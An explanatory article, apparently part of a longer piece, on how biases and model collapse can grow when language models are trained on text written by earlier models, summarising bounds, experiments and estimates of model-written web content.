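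Base models give many different wrong answers, so losing some of that variety did not hurt users. When the researchers looked only at correct responses, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming problems and 83% remained on instructions with checkable requirements. Other evidence on preference training is also mixed. Skobelev and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety in summaries but did not meaningfully reduce it in instruction following.

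In Gadhia and colleagues' stories about workers, nearly three quarters of Olmo 3's shift towards female workers, measured in log odds, also came before any preference training.

These results show that the change happens during fine-tuning, but they don't rule out judges and rewards as a cause. Olmo 3 Think trained on reasoning examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Both had gone through their own post-training, so Olmo 3 could have acquired the effects of their rewards by imitating their examples.

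## Training on text that models wrote

The developers of Olmo 3 Think deliberately trained it on model-written examples. Developers who collect text from the web also take in model output unintentionally, because people now publish what models write. Training on such text can pass a distortion from one model to the next and enlarge it, but only if the models already make an error that training can amplify. In tests on small language models, political and gender bias usually grew when model text replaced much of the human text. Keeping human text in the mix slowed the growth and sometimes reversed it.

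### The loop and model collapse

After a developer trains a model on human text, people publish some of the model's output, and the developer's next collection of web text contains both human and model text. The next model learns from that mixture, and the cycle repeats. Even a model that imitated the mixture perfectly would match its rates instead of people's. Suppose a phrase occurs in 1% of human texts and 5% of model texts, and models wrote a third of the collection. The next model would use the phrase in 2.3% of its texts even with perfect learning and plain sampling. If it also amplified the phrase fivefold, as the first model did, the rate would rise to nearly 12%.

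A bias can grow in this way while the text stays fluent and varied. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that model collapse can happen without any bias. They consider a model that copies the frequencies in its training set exactly and writes the next training set by plain sampling. Each set is finite, so some rare items are missing by chance, and later models can't recover them. An item with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a set of 1,000 texts.

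After enough generations in a chain of models, only one kind of text remains, and the chance that a given kind survives equals its original rate. If 10% of human texts have some property, about 10% of such chains would end with the property in every text and 90% would end with it in none, so the average rate across chains would still be 10%.

Chance alone reduces variety slowly in a large collection of texts. The probability that two texts differ in the property shrinks by a fraction 1/M per generation, where M is the number of texts, so a million texts would take about 700,000 generations to lose half their variety. Shumailov and colleagues name two other sources of error that can speed up collapse: networks too limited to represent the data and imperfect training methods.

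### A limit on growing bias

Taori and Hashimoto worked out how far a bias can grow. They call a training method consistently calibrated if the rate of a property in the model's output stays within some error δ of its rate in the training data, whatever those data contain. In each round, m new human samples and k new model samples join everything collected so far. The model's rate then never differs from the original human rate by more than

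(m + k) / m × δ

In the long run, models will have written a share s = k / (m + k) of the collection. If the models' excess over the human rate is E, the collection's excess is sE, and the next model adds at most δ. The excess stops growing when E = sE + δ, which gives the same limit, E = δ / (1 − s). The factor 1 / (1 − s) is 1.54 when models wrote 35% of the samples and 10 when they wrote 90%. If δ is zero, the excess is zero too, so the loop only multiplies an error that the models already make.

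Estimating δ is difficult. Taori and Hashimoto use the first model's error, which they acknowledge may be too low because models can make larger errors on later data. Suppose people choose one of two words 60% of the time, and every model learns its data perfectly but writes at a temperature of 0.8. The first model uses that word 62.4% of the time, an error of 2.4 points. The table compares the limit calculated from that error with the rate the models would reach.

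| Share of new text that models wrote | Factor | Limit from the first model's error | Rate the models reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 63% | 63% |
| 35% | 1.54 | 64% | 64% |
| 50% | 2 | 65% | 66% |
| 80% | 5 | 72% | 85% |
| 90% | 10 | 84% | 95% |

The estimate fails at high shares because the same temperature adds as many as 5 percentage points once the word's share in the data is near 80%. The theorem still holds because its δ must cover the largest error on any data. Without new human text there is no limit, and the tenth model would use the word 98% of the time.

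Preference training can cause the same problem, because a reward multiplies a property's odds. If post-training tripled the rate of a rare phrase, whatever its starting rate, it would be enough for models to have written 35% of each new model's training text for the rate to keep rising until the phrase was no longer rare.

### Sampling and beam search in the loop

Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop in three settings. In the first, they trained an image classifier on a collection in which half the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when models labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when they labelled 50%.

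The second setting was the image-labelling task in which Zhao and colleagues first measured bias amplification. For activities with a moderate female majority, 70% of the people in the dataset were women, but the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when 80% of the labels came from models and 95% when 50% did. In the 80% case, 20 of the 27 points of excess were present in the first model's output, before any model had been trained on another's labels. In activities with a male majority, the share labelled as women fell below 10%, so the loop exaggerated both stereotypes. The theorem gave no useful limit here, because five times an error of 20 points is 100 points.

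In the third setting, text, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 20,000 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts and added 5,000 sentences per round. In 4,000 of these, the model had completed a human opening. Over 13 rounds, they measured toxicity and the number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text in this setting.

| Measure | Nucleus sampling, first to last model | Beam search, first to last model |
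|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs (23% in the human data) | 14.5% to 14.5% | 14.5% to 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per output | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

Toxicity never exceeded the human rate. The first model was less toxic than its training data, and under beam search, repeated training on model-written text widened that gap. Repetition increased, and under beam search it exceeded the limit calculated from the first model's error. This can happen when the error grows over successive rounds of training.

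Fine-tuning each model for five times as long cut the final number of quotation marks under beam search from 5.7 to 0.8. A model that has nearly memorised its examples tends to reproduce their frequencies. But the first model trained this way had a perplexity of 599 on new text instead of 32, and a quarter of its five-word sequences were copied from the training data.

### Political and gender bias

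Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tested the loop without adding new human text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then continued each article's title and every 64-token block of its text, and the next model trained only on these continuations. A classifier judged 53.7% of the first model's articles to be right-leaning. That share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation, when almost no articles were classified as left-leaning. As with the image labels, more than half of the increase over the one-third share in the human articles appeared before any model had trained on model-written text.

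The models generated text without randomness, which can itself exaggerate a political lean. The later figures also come from badly damaged text. One article from the tenth generation consists largely of "the president" repeated, yet the classifier gave it a 58% probability of being right-leaning.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) used the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B and 27,752 human biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. In one condition, the model completed biographies from their first 30 tokens, so people had written nearly half of the text. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The next round of training either continued from the latest model or restarted from an earlier one.

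In the bias test, each model read human biographies and chose between the right profession and a wrong one. The table shows the typical difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, in percentage points. Every version started at 13.2.

| Training text | Next round of training | Highest gap | Gap after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | Continues | 13.2 | 12.6 |
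| Human openings, model endings | Continues | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Human openings, model endings | Restarts | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies by the model | Continues | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Whole biographies by the model | Restarts | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Training on model-written text widened the gap in all four conditions, while training on human text alone did not. In the condition with the largest final gap, the model's recognition rate for male nurses was 43 points lower than for female nurses, up from 9 points lower at the start. The gap didn't always grow steadily. In the third row, it was 17.5 points after one round and 17.9 after five. In the fourth row, it returned almost to its starting value, but by then the model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen to the level of guessing.

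Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before other signs of collapse appear. The general knowledge score is a poor marker of collapse here, because it also fell from 42% to 35% in the model trained only on human text. The gap measures how well a model recognises professions, not how often its own writing links women with nursing.

A third experiment added fresh human posts in every round. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and found that political bias grew, shrank or reversed depending on the political lean of the human posts. These models are all less than a two-hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 405B and learned from narrow fine-tuning sets, so the effects may differ in size in models trained on trillions of tokens.

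### Drift towards the learner's own preferences

Research on iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous one's output, suggests why a bias might keep moving in one direction. One example is a language passed from generation to generation. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) summarises the main theorem, which Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007. If the learners follow the rules of probability and share a prior (their expectations before seeing any data), the chain of learners ends up reflecting that prior, whatever the first learner saw.

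The process alternates between inferring a language from some sentences and producing new sentences in that language. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) identifies this as a Gibbs sampler, a standard way of drawing from a joint distribution, here over languages and sentences. No information enters from outside, so in the long run each language appears with its prior probability.

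For a single rate the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a learner sees M examples and that its prior counts as much as w further examples with a preferred rate. On average,

next rate = (M × current rate + w × preferred rate) / (M + w)

If each generation learns from 90 examples and has a prior worth 10 examples, the rate at which it uses a form moves a tenth of the way towards the prior rate. If people use the form 60% of the time and the prior rate is 90%, the rate reaches 80% after ten generations. If the prior rate is 20%, it falls to 34%. The same loop can therefore amplify a property or reduce it, and using more examples in each generation slows the change.

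Experiments show similar drift in neural networks. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes chains of small networks that learned the meanings of quantifiers, words such as "some" and "most". Individual networks learned monotone quantifiers, such as "at least three", which stay true when the number rises, slightly more easily than others. Over 300 generations, this difference was enough to produce monotone quantifiers from random starting points. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) concludes that repeated transmission through language models slowly shapes text to suit the models instead of people.

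Guo and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on model-written text for ten generations, restarting from the same base model each time. Rare forms disappeared first, and regular word forms became more common. A score for how consistently similar meanings take similar sentence structures rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a shorter experiment could have missed the decline. Keeping only the 70% of passages that did best on tasks such as question answering sustained the score, while keeping a random 70% did not. The default sampling settings, a temperature of 0.8 and nucleus sampling, also favour common forms, so the drift may not come from the models' priors alone.

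A simple return to the prior also does not explain the results of Wang and colleagues. GPT-2 produced 46.8% right-leaning articles before any fine-tuning, and the first fine-tuned model produced 53.7%. A return to the prior would have lowered that share in later models, but it rose to 67.6%.

### Whether keeping human text helps

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles, then used beam search to generate training text for each successive model. When this text replaced all the human text, later models became worse at predicting real articles. They produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in the training data, performance declined only slightly.

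Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that replacing all earlier training text with model output is unrealistic, because new text on the web is added to the old. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. Replacing the training text with model output in each round raised the loss on stories like the originals. Adding the output to all earlier text kept the loss level or lowered it. The larger training set did not fully explain this result, since models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic text still got worse, though more slowly.

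Linear regression, a simple statistical model, illustrates the difference between replacing data and accumulating it. If each round replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, round i adds error proportional to 1/i². The total error then stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

The two results are compatible, because Shumailov and colleagues also found that some human text prevents most of the damage. A model trained on accumulated text still ends up worse than one trained on human text alone, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025). *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which regularly adding new human data prevents collapse.

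A bias can grow even when collapse is prevented. Gerstgrasser and colleagues measured average loss, which a rare phrase barely affects. In Taori and Hashimoto's image-labelling test, all the original data stayed in the collection and people labelled half of the new pictures, yet the share of women rose from 90% to 95%.

Human text helped in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Keeping 10% of the real articles lowered the right-leaning share to 41.9% in the tenth generation, and accumulating all earlier text lowered it to 42.7%. Both shares are below the first model's 53.7% but above the one-third share in the human text.

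Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that keeping human text can fail to prevent amplification, citing a second test that started with only centrist articles. The centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even though they kept some of the original articles. But all the human articles in that test were centrist, so the models were moving towards the human rate of 100%, not beyond it.

The study's other evidence that bias and collapse have separate causes comes from GPT-2's neurons. Changes in 3,243 of the 9,216 neurons correlated with changes in bias, and changes in 1,033 correlated with changes in text quality. The two sets shared 389 neurons, close to the 363 expected if they were unrelated. This is consistent with separate causes, but the correlations don't show that any of these neurons produces bias or poor text.

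### How much model text the web contains

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic detector on 490,000 English web pages that Common Crawl had collected since 2021. Of the 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed signs that a model had written or substantially edited them. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. Graphite has estimated the share at about half, but only for new articles.

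The 35% figure is less certain than the 10% figure. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center notes that these are not a random sample. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, when people must have written nearly all pages. A separate study by Dolezal and colleagues, using the Internet Archive, also estimated 35% for new websites.

In pages published after ChatGPT's release, constructions such as "not just X" rose from 0.87 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 2.36 in early 2026. The first figure is uncertain because few pages in early 2023 could be dated to after the release. The rate had already reached 1.88 by the second half of that year.

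If models continued to write 35% of new text, and developers collected new text without filtering it, the feedback loop would multiply a constant error by at most 1.54, so an initial excess of two points would grow to about three. An error that grows with the rate, as when post-training triples the frequency of a phrase, could grow much more. But text from other model families dilutes a pattern that only one family has, and developers change their training between versions.

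The share also varies widely between parts of the web. In early 2026, the detector flagged about 9% of pages on .com addresses but only about 1% on .edu and .gov addresses. Kovač and colleagues found that human text from one kind of site has little influence on what a model writes for another, so a bias could grow in marketing copy while academic prose hardly changed. On one collection of tweets, they saw almost no loss of quality or variety when models wrote a sixteenth of the new text. The losses grew as that share increased, then levelled off when it reached about half.

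Post-training can expose a model to far more synthetic text than the web does, since developers may use it for most of their examples. The factor of 10 for a 90% share is therefore a better estimate for post-training, unless developers filter out the habit. References to goblins spread in OpenAI's models partly because the company trained models on text that its own models had written.

### People who adopt a model's biases

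A bias can also return to the training data through people. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe hiring experiments by Wilson and colleagues in which participants chose candidates with the help of a biased system. When the bias was moderate, participants mirrored the system's racial preferences almost exactly, and they resisted only when it was extreme. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that such decisions feed into the text and ratings that the next models train on. The experiments measured only the system's effect on people, so they don't show how much of the bias would reach a later model.

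Taori and Hashimoto derived their limit by assuming that new human samples always follow the original distribution. These samples pull the rate back towards its starting point. If people's writing becomes more like that of models, as the vocabulary of podcast speakers seems to have done after ChatGPT's release, new human text pulls the rate towards a moving point, and the limit no longer holds.
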